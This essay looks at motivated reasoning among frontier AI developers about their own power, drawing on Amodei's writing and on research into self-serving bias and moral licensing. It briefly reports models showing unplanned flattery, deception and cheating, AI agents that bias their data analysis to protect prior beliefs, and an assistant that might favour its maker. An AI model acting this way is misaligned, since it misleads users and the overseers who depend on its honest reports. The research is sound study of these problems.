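# Motivated reasoning among AI developers about the power their systems confer

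## What power AI developers hold and what motivated reasoning means

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The people who run these companies have gained considerable influence over users, markets and governments, and each of them eventually has to decide whether that influence is safe in their hands. They are in an awkward position to judge, because answering yes lets them keep it. Motivated reasoning is psychologists' term for thinking that is biased towards the answer a person would like. Developers who trust themselves may still be right, since some beliefs are both convenient and true, and much of the difficulty is in telling these from beliefs that are only convenient.

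### What the developers hold

Power here means the ability to shape what many others can do, know or decide, whether or not anyone uses it. For example, a company that could bias the answers a billion people receive has power over them even if it never does so.

The most visible kind of power is reach. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, had already given the weekly figure on November 2, according to the research firm Sacra. It was 900 million in late February, and CTV News reported at the end of July that OpenAI had passed a billion active users. ChatGPT is also becoming more involved in its users' lives. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes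 "dots", assistants that take on continuing duties, learn what matters to a user and offer help before the user asks. For example, a dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price, and start a refund request once the user approves. Unlike a search engine, which waits for a question, an assistant of this sort can raise a subject itself, so the company's design choices also affect which subjects come up.

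AI developers' wealth has also grown. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that AI investment added $550 billion to the net worth of American technology billionaires in 2025. That figure covers the whole sector, and the founders of frontier developers hold only part of it. Amodei and his six Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge limits what they can keep, but presumably they will still choose who receives the money, which is also a kind of power. The companies can also affect other people's wealth. In February 2026, investors began to fear that Anthropic's Claude Cowork, with its add-ons for sales and finance work, would make older software products obsolete, and a trillion-dollar sell-off of software shares followed.

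Developers also decide, within limits, what their models value and what they refuse to do. According to Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, a model first learns a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from a huge volume of human writing. Later training probably selects among these, and it can also teach the model how to go about its tasks. Companies want the resulting model to follow instructions, perhaps with an exception for dangerous or illegal requests. The company decides where that exception begins, and its choice applies in every conversation at once. This control is far from complete. Amodei calls the process more art than science, and lists flattery, deception and cheating among the unplanned behaviours it has produced.

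Developers also get first access to their own models, which they can put to work months before the public sees them. In January, according to Amodei, AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up the building of the next generation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on the essay put the share at 90%. Amodei thought that one generation of AI might be building the next by itself within one to two years. He worries that this loop could help an authoritarian country that is ahead pull further ahead, but it could do the same for a company.

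Governments have become customers of AI developers. Amodei writes that Anthropic considers it important to provide AI to the intelligence and defence communities of the United States and its democratic allies. OpenAI's funding announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone*, lists governments among those building on the company's platform. An agency that relies on a company's model has good reason to listen to that company. How much influence over policy this gives the company is harder to say, since a government can stop using the model or legislate.

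### Amodei on the power of AI companies

Some of the plainest statements about this power come from Amodei, who holds some of it. In his January essay he ranks the actors who might use "powerful AI" to seize or entrench power. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. This is close to what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres. He writes that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one.

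His reasons are similar to the list above. AI companies control large data centres, train the frontier models and know best how to use them. Some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day (ChatGPT now reaches more), and he thinks they could use their products to brainwash those people. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what an AI-run autocracy would need is illegal for a company to build, or at least very suspicious.

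That argument is why companies are at the bottom of the list, and it is fairly convincing for drone armies and mass surveillance. It is weaker for persuasion, as Amodei acknowledges, because the company already owns the channel and needs nobody's permission. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is enough to restrain AI companies. He suggests, among other things, that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware in private or use their products as propaganda in their own favour.

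In February he returned to the subject on a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, saying he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo, who reports the interview for Fortune, also quotes him on the "certain randomness" in who ends up leading such companies. Chance plausibly explains who the leaders are. It explains less about how much power they hold, because the companies deliberately sought money and users. OpenAI, for example, describes its funding partnerships as a way to expand its global reach. Even if the concentration of power was an accident, that is no reason for it to continue.

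### Motivated reasoning and its lookalikes

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard description of motivated reasoning in 1990: people are more likely to arrive at the conclusions they want to arrive at. Their wish for a conclusion, often unnoticed, shapes how they look for evidence and weigh it. In a review of the research, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) separate two goals that can drive a person's thinking, being accurate and reaching a particular answer. A person can hold both strongly at once, and the term "motivated reasoning" usually applies when the wish for a particular answer prevails. So a developer who says she badly wants to get the question right may be telling the truth and still be reasoning this way.

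A hypothetical case helps distinguish motivated reasoning from other things. Suppose the founder of an AI company owns a tenth of its shares. Her shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, so she has about 53% of the votes. Before a new funding round, the board asks her to convert her shares into ordinary ones. She thinks about it for a month and replies that the company will be safer if she keeps control.

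She may be lying. In that case she thinks the board is right, or doesn't much care, and says "safer" because it sounds better than "mine". An old email could show that her private view differs from her public one.

She may instead have made an honest mistake. Her lawyers sent her a summary of what happened at twenty companies whose founders gave up control, and somebody had put the good outcomes in the wrong column. She would have followed the summary whichever choice it supported, and she would convert the shares if someone showed her the error.

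In the motivated version, the summary is accurate and its findings are mixed. She finds the companies that did badly after the founder gave up control instructive, but she doubts that the successful ones are comparable because they were smaller, had easier markets or, in one case, made software for dentists. She compares herself with the most reckless buyer she can imagine, and never with a competent independent board. She believes everything she tells the directors, and each step of her reasoning would hold up to a question or two, but she demands more proof from cases that favor giving up control than from cases that favor keeping it. People ordinarily reason this way if Hutmacher and colleagues are right that even motivated reasoners want to look rational to themselves and need some evidence for their conclusions.

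She may also be right. If a large investor has put in writing that he will close the safety team as soon as he has the votes, and nothing in the company's charter would stop him, there is a good argument for her keeping control, at least until someone changes the charter. The fact that she stays rich and in charge is no objection to the argument, which would be equally good if it came from someone who owned no shares.

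Soundness is a property of the argument, though, while lying, error and motivated reasoning describe what happened in her mind, so a sound argument can come from motivated reasoning. She may have looked for a reason to keep her vote and happened to find a good one. Exposing her motive would then not refute the argument, and the board could infer little from the argument's quality about how she will reason next time. If founders in general kept concluding that founders should keep control, the pattern would look like a self-serving bias, the tendency to judge what is true or fair in the way that benefits oneself. Motivated reasoning is one process that could produce such a pattern, but not the only one.

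Another explanation is ordinary prior belief. People very often already believe what they want to be true, so the effects of belief and desire are hard to tell apart. Researchers call this the observational equivalence problem. The founder presumably started her company because she expected to run it well. When she doubts a report that says otherwise, she may be protecting her vote, or she may be doubting it as anyone would doubt a document that contradicts years of experience. Experimenters can partly distinguish the two by measuring beliefs and wishes separately. Nobody can do that with a founder's memo, so outside experiments the usable evidence is what people wrote and did, and their motives can only be inferred.

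The same caution applies to statements that seem to go against the speaker's interests. Angelo reports that Amodei has said warning about risks is not in Anthropic's commercial interest. A sceptic can reply that a reputation for candour also attracts customers. Both are guesses about motive, and neither affects whether the warnings are correct.

Some theorists deny that the founder's extra doubt is a fault. On a Bayesian view, a reasoner should weigh new evidence against everything she has already learned, so a report that clashes with a well-founded belief probably does contain a flaw, and she is right to look harder for it. The usual reply is that this works only if she formed the earlier belief in a sound way. That reply has some force here, since much of what a founder hears about her own judgment comes from people she hired. Hutmacher and colleagues add that the dispute may matter less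 in practice than in theory, because public argument suffers when people read the same evidence differently depending on their existing views, even if each is being rational. When the founder has a controlling vote, her reading of the evidence also affects everyone else.

### Why one's own power is hard to judge

Motivated reasoning cannot make people believe whatever they like. Someone who wrongly thinks she is a gifted athlete soon finds out when she has to perform, and Hutmacher and colleagues use a similar case to illustrate this limit. Motivated reasoning is easiest to sustain when the evidence is ambiguous and errors take a long time to show.

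Developers can test much of their technical work directly. An engineer who thinks a new training method will help can run it and look at the result. There is no comparable test for a founder's belief that the world is safer with her in control. Five years without a disaster could mean that she was careful, or that she was careless and lucky. If a disaster does happen, she can say it would have been worse under someone else, and nobody can rerun those years to check. Amodei argues that people who don't build AI systems every day are badly calibrated about how such systems behave, and he may well be right. But the daily work that corrects developers' beliefs about models does very little to correct their beliefs about whether they are fit to hold the power those models confer.

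There is also no agreed measure of "safe hands" or "responsible", and the verdict can depend on what a developer is compared with. In one of the review's examples, a voter judges a disliked politician by how politicians ought to behave, and a favourite by how other politicians actually behave. A developer can likewise compare herself with the least scrupulous rival or with a properly accountable institution, and nobody forces her to make the harder comparison.

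A founder has a lot to gain from believing that she should have the controlling vote, and her incentives all favour that belief. Psychologists disagree on whether money can bias reasoning by itself or only when a person's self-image is also at stake, but this hardly matters for a founder, who has both at stake. If she decides that she should not have the controlling vote, she gives up leverage worth a fortune, some of her standing among her peers, and a story in which her working life has been for everyone's good. The belief may even help her raise money, because people who think well of themselves may find it easier to convince others, presumably including investors. Amodei describes the temptation for whole societies, calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. Axios warns that so much money and power will also tempt the industry's leaders to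 play down the risks.

Other motives partly counteract this bias. A developer whose self-respect depends on being careful has a reason to look for her own faults, and she still wants to be accurate when a vote is at stake. But she can satisfy much of that wish by hiring a good safety team, without changing who holds the vote.

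## How people come to believe what serves them

A founder who wants to keep her controlling vote first has to persuade herself that she should. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that people do this with the same mental processes they use for all other reasoning, and that what they want to believe affects which memories and rules of inference they use. They try to build a case that would satisfy a neutral observer, and if they can't, they usually give up the conclusion.

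### From a wish to a conviction

What people want to believe about themselves can affect what they remember. Kunda describes experiments in which she and two colleagues led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. Students who had come to prefer introversion recalled more memories of introverted behaviour, and recalled them sooner. But the facts still limited what students believed about themselves. In a related experiment, extraverts who had just heard the case for introversion still described themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did.

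The founder's memory may well work the same way. When she asks herself whether the company is safe with her, she remembers the launch she delayed for extra testing. The launch she rushed because a rival had announced its own comes to mind later, or not at all that day. Since what she remembers is accurate, she has no warning that it is incomplete.

A founder who asks whether she is responsible also has some freedom to choose what "responsible" means. Kunda reviews work by David Dunning and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to call themselves above average on vague traits than on well-defined ones. The effect shrinks when the experimenter supplies a definition. "Responsible" is vague enough that a founder with a large safety team can take it to mean having such a team, and a founder who publishes her research can take it to mean openness.

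She also encounters evidence she didn't look for, such as the report her lawyers put on her desk. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described a double standard in how people judge such evidence. They ask "Can I believe it?" about a conclusion they like and "Must I believe it?" about one they dislike. One respectable reason in favour is enough to answer yes to the first question, and one respectable objection is enough to answer no to the second. Real evidence nearly always supplies both, so she can accept what she likes and reject what she doesn't without saying anything false. She objects that the report covers only twenty companies, but she might have considered that enough if it had come down firmly on the side of founders.

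Hutmacher and colleagues distinguish two ways people could come to believe what serves them. They may examine unwelcome evidence closely and accept welcome evidence with little scrutiny, or they may apply different rules to each, for example by caring about sample size only when they dislike the result. People could easily do both at once.

By the end she has many reasons, most of them true, and clearly remembers working hard. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity". In Kunda's account, people don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Hard work doesn't always prevent this. In a 1976 experiment, Berscheid and three colleagues showed people a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom the viewer expected to date. Viewers paid more attention to the prospective date, remembered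 more about that person, liked that person better, and were more confident in their judgments. Kunda suggests that they wanted an accurate picture and also wanted the date to be nice, so they looked closely and still saw what they hoped for. If so, the month the founder spent thinking about the board's request is weak evidence that she thought about it fairly.

The evidence is better for some steps than for others. Hutmacher and colleagues report that, on average, people do remember information better when it agrees with their views, but the difference is small and varies a lot between studies. People also sometimes seek out unwelcome information in order to explain it away, so a founder who reads all her critics may just be preparing her replies. The clearest results are about how people judge evidence once they have it.

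### Two sides with one case file

A good way to detect motivated reasoning is to give people the same evidence but different interests. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues did this with a lawsuit. In the 1993 version, 80 undergraduates and 80 law students read the file of a real motorcycle accident in Texas. The motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and no witness had seen the collision. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to one side, asked them to guess what a judge had awarded and what settlement a neutral person would consider fair, and then had them bargain in pairs.

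Students on the motorcyclist's side guessed an award $14,527 higher, on average, than students on the driver's side, and thought a fair settlement would be $17,709 higher, according to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. Both differences are large compared with the actual award of $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour. The further apart two bargainers were, the longer they took and the more often they failed to agree.

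Stubbornness could also explain that last finding, since a stubborn person might both guess high and refuse to settle. So in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer varied when participants learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the 27-page file. Other pairs read the file, guessed the award and judged what was fair before learning which side they were on. The reasoning, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that it is easier to read a file in a slanted way than to change an unslanted estimate afterwards. Consistent with this, 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, against 6% of those who learned them late. Participants also earned a dollar for guessing within $5,000 of the real award, which gave them a small financial reason not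 to exaggerate on purpose. A founder is always in the position of the pairs who knew their roles first, because she already knows she is a founder when she reads a report on founder control.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment using computers. People who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. They also found that slanted weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. These experiments seem to be better evidence that a role slants judgment than of how often the slant prevents a settlement.

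The gap in the guesses, at least, has turned up repeatedly. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff ran the same case with business students. Among the 26 pairs who bargained without special instructions, the two sides' guesses were $21,783 apart on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced both figures. Stark and Milyavsky gave the file to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side instead of as the parties. The bias appeared again and was stronger in students who especially disliked ambiguity.

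Ideas of fairness shift in much the same way as predictions. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which David Messick and Keith Sentis told people that one worker had received $25 for seven hours and asked what another should get for ten. People asked to think of themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, and those in the seven-hour role said $30.29. The same hourly rate would come to $35.71, so the ten-hour group stayed close to equal hourly pay, while the seven-hour group's average was about halfway between that and paying both workers the same $25. Both principles are reasonable, and each group leaned towards the one that favoured it.

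Experience may not help much. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of 2,000 California civil trials in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants did worse at trial than an offer they had turned down. Clients of more experienced lawyers did so just as often. Some of these plaintiffs and defendants had taken a sensible gamble and lost, and optimists are probably overrepresented in cases that reach trial.

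*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other school districts they considered comparable to their own, and each side tended to name districts that suited its own case. Autor cautions that some negotiators may have answered strategically.

### Choosing not to find out

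People can also protect a conclusion by not asking a question that might undermine it. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had people divide money with a stranger. In the plain version, each person could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the even split.

In another version, the chooser saw only her own payoffs, $6 or $5. The $6 option left the stranger with either $1 or $5, determined at random, and she could click a button for free to find out which. More than two in five choosers never clicked. Among those whose payoffs were in fact the same as in the plain version, fewer than two in five chose the even split.

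Someone who wanted the stranger to do well would have clicked, and someone who cared only about money would have taken the $6 in the plain version too. Many people apparently wanted the $6 without feeling that they had taken it from anybody, and staying ignorant made that possible. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which makes it unlikely that people were only trying to look good to the researchers. Sharing the decision had a similar effect. *Moral Wiggle Room* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) describes a version in which the stranger lost out only if two people both chose the selfish option, and each of them became much more likely to choose it.

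These people could keep a useful doubt open without believing anything false. An AI company could do the same by never testing, for example, whether its assistant speaks more favorably of the company than of its rivals. As long as nobody runs the test, everyone there can sincerely say they know of no problem.

### Seeing bias in other people

Knowing about the self-serving bias helps less than one would hope. In earlier experiments, Babcock and colleagues had told some bargainers about it, but this didn't change the size of the bias or how often they settled. The bargainers expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

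Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this pattern the bias blind spot in 2002. In three surveys, they asked people how prone they were to various biases and how prone others were. The others were the average American in one survey, classmates in a seminar in another and fellow travellers at an airport in the third. Respondents rated themselves as less biased each time. The students in a seminar may well be less biased than the average American, but they can't, on average, be less biased than their classmates.

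Pronin and colleagues then asked people who had rated themselves better than average on various qualities to read a description of that tendency. The participants insisted that their own ratings were accurate and objective. In a final experiment, people explained their test results in ways that flattered them. They noticed when a peer did this but denied doing it themselves.

Kunda's account suggests why looking inward doesn't help people detect their own bias. What a person wants to believe affects what comes to mind, so when she searches her thoughts for bias, she finds only her reasons. When she looks at somebody else, she can see what he stands to gain, and his reasons are less vivid to her. A developer may therefore explain very well how a rival has talked himself into trusting his own power and still have no idea whether she has done the same.

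### What half weight does to a belief

Simple arithmetic shows how far a modest bias can shift someone's beliefs. Suppose the founder starts out 50% confident that the company is safer with her in control, which is odds of 1 to 1. She then receives two signals for the claim and two against it. Each favourable signal is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and each unfavourable signal is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A fair reasoner doubles her odds for each favourable signal and halves them for each unfavourable one, so she ends up back at 50%.

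Now suppose the founder gives unwelcome signals half weight. It is natural to apply this discount to the log-odds (the logarithms of the odds), because they add from one signal to the next. Halving a signal's log-odds means taking the square root of its ratio, so each unfavourable signal now divides her odds by about 1.41 instead of 2. The two favourable signals multiply her odds by 4 and the two unfavourable ones together divide them by only 2, so she ends at 2 to 1, or 67%.

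More evidence makes things worse, as long as it stays mixed.

| Signals for and against | Fair reasoner | Half weight for unwelcome signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for, 2 against | 50% | 67% |
| 10 for, 10 against | 50% | 97% |
| 4 for, 6 against | 20% | 67% |
| 4 for, 8 against | 6% | 50% |

At this discount, unfavourable signals have to outnumber favourable ones by more than two to one before she begins to doubt herself. She never ignores a signal, and she could truthfully tell the board that she lowered her confidence every time bad news came in.

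Half weight is only an illustration, and nobody has measured a founder's discount. But an experiment in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) suggests a similar pattern. People negotiated in a simulated labour dispute, where failing to settle meant a costly strike. When they received more background information about the dispute, the two sides' ideas of fairness became more self-serving, presumably because each side had more material to choose from.

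### Telling bias from a fair difference of opinion

A belief of 67% doesn't show how a founder reached it. Another founder might have started at 67%, because she had already run a company well for ten years, and then given the four signals their full weight. A third might have started at 50% and weighed everything fairly, but also seen one favourable signal that her board had not. All three want to keep their votes and are equally confident that they should, but only the one who discounts bad news is biased.

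The Bayesian defence of doubting an unwelcome report can be illustrated with an example. Suppose a source is equally likely to be perfectly accurate or no better than a coin flip, and it reports that founder control is dangerous. A founder who was 90% sure that her control was safe should drop to 75%, and should now put the chance that the source is accurate at 17%. A critic who was 10% sure that it was safe should drop to about 4%, and should put the chance that the source is accurate at 64%. They now disagree about whether the source is any good, even though both have followed the rules of probability exactly. But the report should make both of them less sure that founder control is safe, so a founder who went from 90% to 95% after reading it would be making a mistake.

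It is therefore a weak objection to a developer that she believes what suits her, or that she is hard on her critics' evidence. Her wish for the belief to be true may also have biased her before she weighed any of that evidence. If it raised her initial confidence in the belief from 50% to 67% and she has updated correctly ever since, nobody could detect the bias by watching her update, because she will respond to evidence exactly as an honest person who started at 67% would.

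Bias in how people weigh evidence is easier to detect, at least in principle. Suppose the founder who started at 67% and the one who reached it by discounting bad news each get sixteen more signals, eight for and eight against. The fair founder stays at 67%, while the biased one climbs to 97%. But this test requires knowing how strong each signal is, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

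In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler found that people trusted a source more when its message suited their politics, even though the message gave them no reason to. He asked factual questions on politically charged subjects such as crime, and had people give an answer that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They were then told that the truth was higher, or lower, than their answer, and had to judge whether the source of that message was always truthful or always false. Since they considered both directions equally likely, neither message was evidence about the source, whatever they had believed beforehand.

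Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy, and some did so without knowing its results. Both their beliefs and their wishes affected the ratings. This is good evidence that wishes matter, but the experiment doesn't fully separate wishes from beliefs, since some people may have believed the policy worked because they wanted it to.

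A researcher can also examine the steps that lead to a conclusion. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, did this with four AI systems, whose commands and analyses are easy to record. In one task, the systems had to decide from 20,000 invented health records whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data stayed the same, but Yang labelled the exposure "alcohol", "Covid vaccine" or "X". The systems answered yes most often for alcohol and least often for the vaccine, in line with beliefs Yang had measured beforehand. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning could explain that difference. But the label also changed how some of the systems worked, including how many analyses they ran and which statistical models they chose.

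Yang treats this uneven searching as a sign of motivated reasoning. That is debatable, because a careful analyst also double-checks surprising results, and Yang's definition requires only that the system protect a prior belief, whereas Kunda's requires a wish. The method could still be useful for studying people. If a company ordered a second review of every discouraging safety test but of hardly any encouraging ones, its records would show this, though someone would still have to judge whether the extra reviews were reasonable.

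Several basic questions remain open. Some researchers think that people adjust their beliefs more for good news than for bad, while others suspect that the apparent difference is a statistical artefact of how the experiments work. Wishes may also affect only which evidence people find and how they judge it, and not how they then update their beliefs. In many experiments it isn't clear what an unbiased answer would be, because there is no correct rating for how convincing a piece of evidence should seem.

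Researchers also disagree about whether being good at reasoning protects people from bias. Hutmacher and colleagues cite some studies in which people with stronger scientific reasoning showed less bias, and others in which people used that skill to defend what they already believed. Most AI developers are very good at reasoning, but this evidence doesn't establish whether that makes them fairer judges of their own power or just better at arguing for it.

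## How past good deeds and high position weaken self-scrutiny

A founder who has spent years making AI safer may feel less need to ask whether she should keep her controlling vote. Psychologists call this moral licensing, a proposed effect in which past or promised good conduct makes people freer to behave worse later. In *Moral self-licensing* (2010), Merritt, Effron and Monin argued that good deeds make people feel secure about their own morality, so they can do something dubious without fearing that they are selfish or bigoted. If so, a good record could remove the discomfort that normally leads people to examine their motives. Separate experiments suggest that holding power also makes people worse judges of themselves. Both ideas are popular, but other researchers have had trouble replicating the experiments behind them.

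### Credits and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main accounts of how licensing might work. On the credits account, a good deed raises a person's opinion of herself above the level at which she feels comfortably moral, so she can do something bad without falling below it. A founder who has given a fortune to malaria research might then let herself mislead a regulator, knowing it was wrong but still feeling like a good person on balance.

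On the credentials account, a developer's good record changes how she interprets what she does next, so she doesn't think she is doing anything wrong. Suppose she has hired a large safety team and now refuses to convert her shares. She may see the refusal as another sign of her caution, reasoning that a careless person would never have hired the team.

The two accounts predict licensing in different situations. If good deeds act as credentials, they should license a later act only when it is ambiguous and of the same kind as the good deed. Someone who has shown that he isn't sexist can't use that to interpret his stealing as innocent. If good deeds act as credits, they can license other kinds of conduct, but they shouldn't license an obvious wrong of the same kind as the good deed, because committing it would look hypocritical.

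Keeping a controlling vote is ambiguous, so credentials seem the more likely route for a founder. They would also fit with motivated reasoning, since her good record gives her true and relevant evidence for the conclusion she wants. A board should trust a founder more if she has behaved well for ten years, and she should trust herself more too. She goes wrong only if she uses the record to settle questions it doesn't bear on, such as whether anyone could stop her if she changed.

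### Repeating the experiments

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the first well-known experiments on licensing in 2001. They gave some participants a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements, then asked everyone about a hypothetical hiring decision. People who had rejected the statements were more likely to express a discriminatory preference. In another experiment, people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for the next.

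Psychologists usually express such results as an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Monin and Miller's original effect was 0.87, which is large. In 2015, Irene Blanken and colleagues averaged 91 comparisons from many experiments and got 0.31. They also found that published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were leaving out failed experiments.

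Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this. They used a slightly later collection of experiments that largely overlapped with Blanken's, after fixing errors in it, including a result listed as more than 3 that should have been about 0.5. They then applied two corrections. The first relies on small experiments giving more erratic results than large ones. If journals publish mostly successes, the small experiments they publish will show larger effects than the large ones. The method extrapolates from this trend to an experiment so large that chance plays no part. It gave an effect of −0.05, slightly opposite to the direction moral licensing predicts. The second correction estimates how many unsuccessful experiments are missing and adjusts the average for them, which gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect that the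 low figure may be too low and the high one too high.

Large replications have also found weaker evidence for the effect. Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories ran the same set of studies, repeated Monin and Miller's work with more than 3,000 people in 2016 and found a real but much smaller effect. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 932 Americans, using two hiring decisions. They found almost no effect for ethnicity and an effect in the opposite direction for gender.

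The last column of the table converts each effect size into the chance that a random person from the group given an opportunity to do a good deed behaves worse than a random person from the comparison group. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and 50% would mean no effect.

| Estimate | Effect size | Chance of worse behaviour after a good deed |
|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller, original | 0.87 | 73% |
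| Blanken and colleagues, average | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott, corrected averages | −0.05 and 0.18 | 49% and 55% |
| Many Labs 3 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Xiao and colleagues, ethnicity | 0.02 to 0.08 | 51% to 52% |
| Xiao and colleagues, gender | −0.50 to −0.38 | 36% to 39% |

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, retested 25 findings chosen at random from the licensing literature, with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Random selection matters because researchers may otherwise prefer to repeat famous or doubtful results, which would make the field look worse than it is. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original studies but 8% of the new ones. Another 20% of the new studies showed the opposite effect, and 72% showed no clear effect either way. The original samples were so small that the typical study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of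 the size that Donnelly and colleagues found.

However, they ran all of their experiments online, where participants are usually alone. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combines 115 experiments and compares those in which somebody could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when participants were observed and −0.01 when they were not. The 0.51 figure comes from only 11 results and 546 people, so it could easily change. If the difference is real, it would explain why so many online replications failed.

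If the licensing effect is real, it works mainly through reputation. Once other people have seen someone behave well, she can behave a little worse in front of them and keep their good opinion. This could well apply to founders of AI companies, who act in public much of the time. It would be less informative about their private doubts, because the evidence that good deeds also license people in their own eyes is inconclusive.

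### When good conduct leads to more of it

Good deeds can also make people behave better afterwards, which psychologists call moral consistency. In a 1979 experiment that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to give blood. Charities have long relied on people being more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. One explanation is that people learn what they are like from what they do, so someone who has just helped a blood drive concludes that she is the sort of person who helps, and acts accordingly.

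Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results of both kinds, from more than 31,000 participants. The overall average effect was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, but there were two opposite patterns within the results. A good deed made later bad behaviour, such as cheating, somewhat more likely, with an effect of 0.25. In studies where a small request was followed by a larger one, people became more helpful, with an effect of 0.44 in the direction of consistency.

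Whether the good deed was real also seemed to matter. Experiments in which people actually did something good leaned towards consistency (0.16), while those in which they only imagined doing it leaned towards licensing (0.17). But the blood-drive type of studies all involve real deeds, and they may account for much of the difference.

Theorists have suggested several conditions that determine whether a good deed leads to consistency or licensing. Mullen and Monin, in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), concluded that people are more consistent when they think about how a good deed connects with their values, and more prone to licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. Other studies suggest that good deeds lead to consistency when they required sacrifice and to licensing when they did not. So a founder who thinks "we are people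 who put safety first" should be harder on herself than one who thinks "we have already done a great deal for safety", even if both describe the same work.

The combined data don't support this well, though it is plausible. Ferguson and colleagues sorted the experiments by whether they drew attention to the person's identity or to the deed, and found no reliable difference. They also found more licensing when the good deed and the later act were of different kinds, although credentials should work best when the two are alike. Ambiguity made no difference in the 2025 analysis of observed and unobserved participants. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that no current theory readily explains the results.

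Evidence is mixed on moral licensing, the idea that people behave worse after thinking of themselves as good. In 2009, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked people to write about themselves using words such as "fair" and "generous", and those people then gave less to charity. Karl Aquino and colleagues published a study the same year in which the same exercise made people more helpful. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken and colleagues repeated Sachdeva's work three times, the last time with 940 people, and found no licensing.

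### Working for a good employer

In the closest test in a company, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni asked whether an employer's good works make its workers behave worse. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs, to transcribe images of text, and paid part of the wage in advance. Workers could easily cheat by taking the advance and leaving, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Some workers also read that the employer donated to UNICEF's education programmes. The published version, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), covers more than 1,500 workers and reports that 24% more workers shirked when the donations were mentioned.

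Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an earlier version of the work with more than 3,000 workers. The number of cheaters rose most, by 30%, when the employer said it was donating "on behalf of the workers", which may have let them feel partly responsible for the good deed. In a second experiment, List and Momeni cut wages and donated the money. Redirecting 5% of the wage increased cheating by 25%, and redirecting 29% increased it by 53%. Licensing could explain these increases, but people who earn less may also cheat because they feel underpaid.

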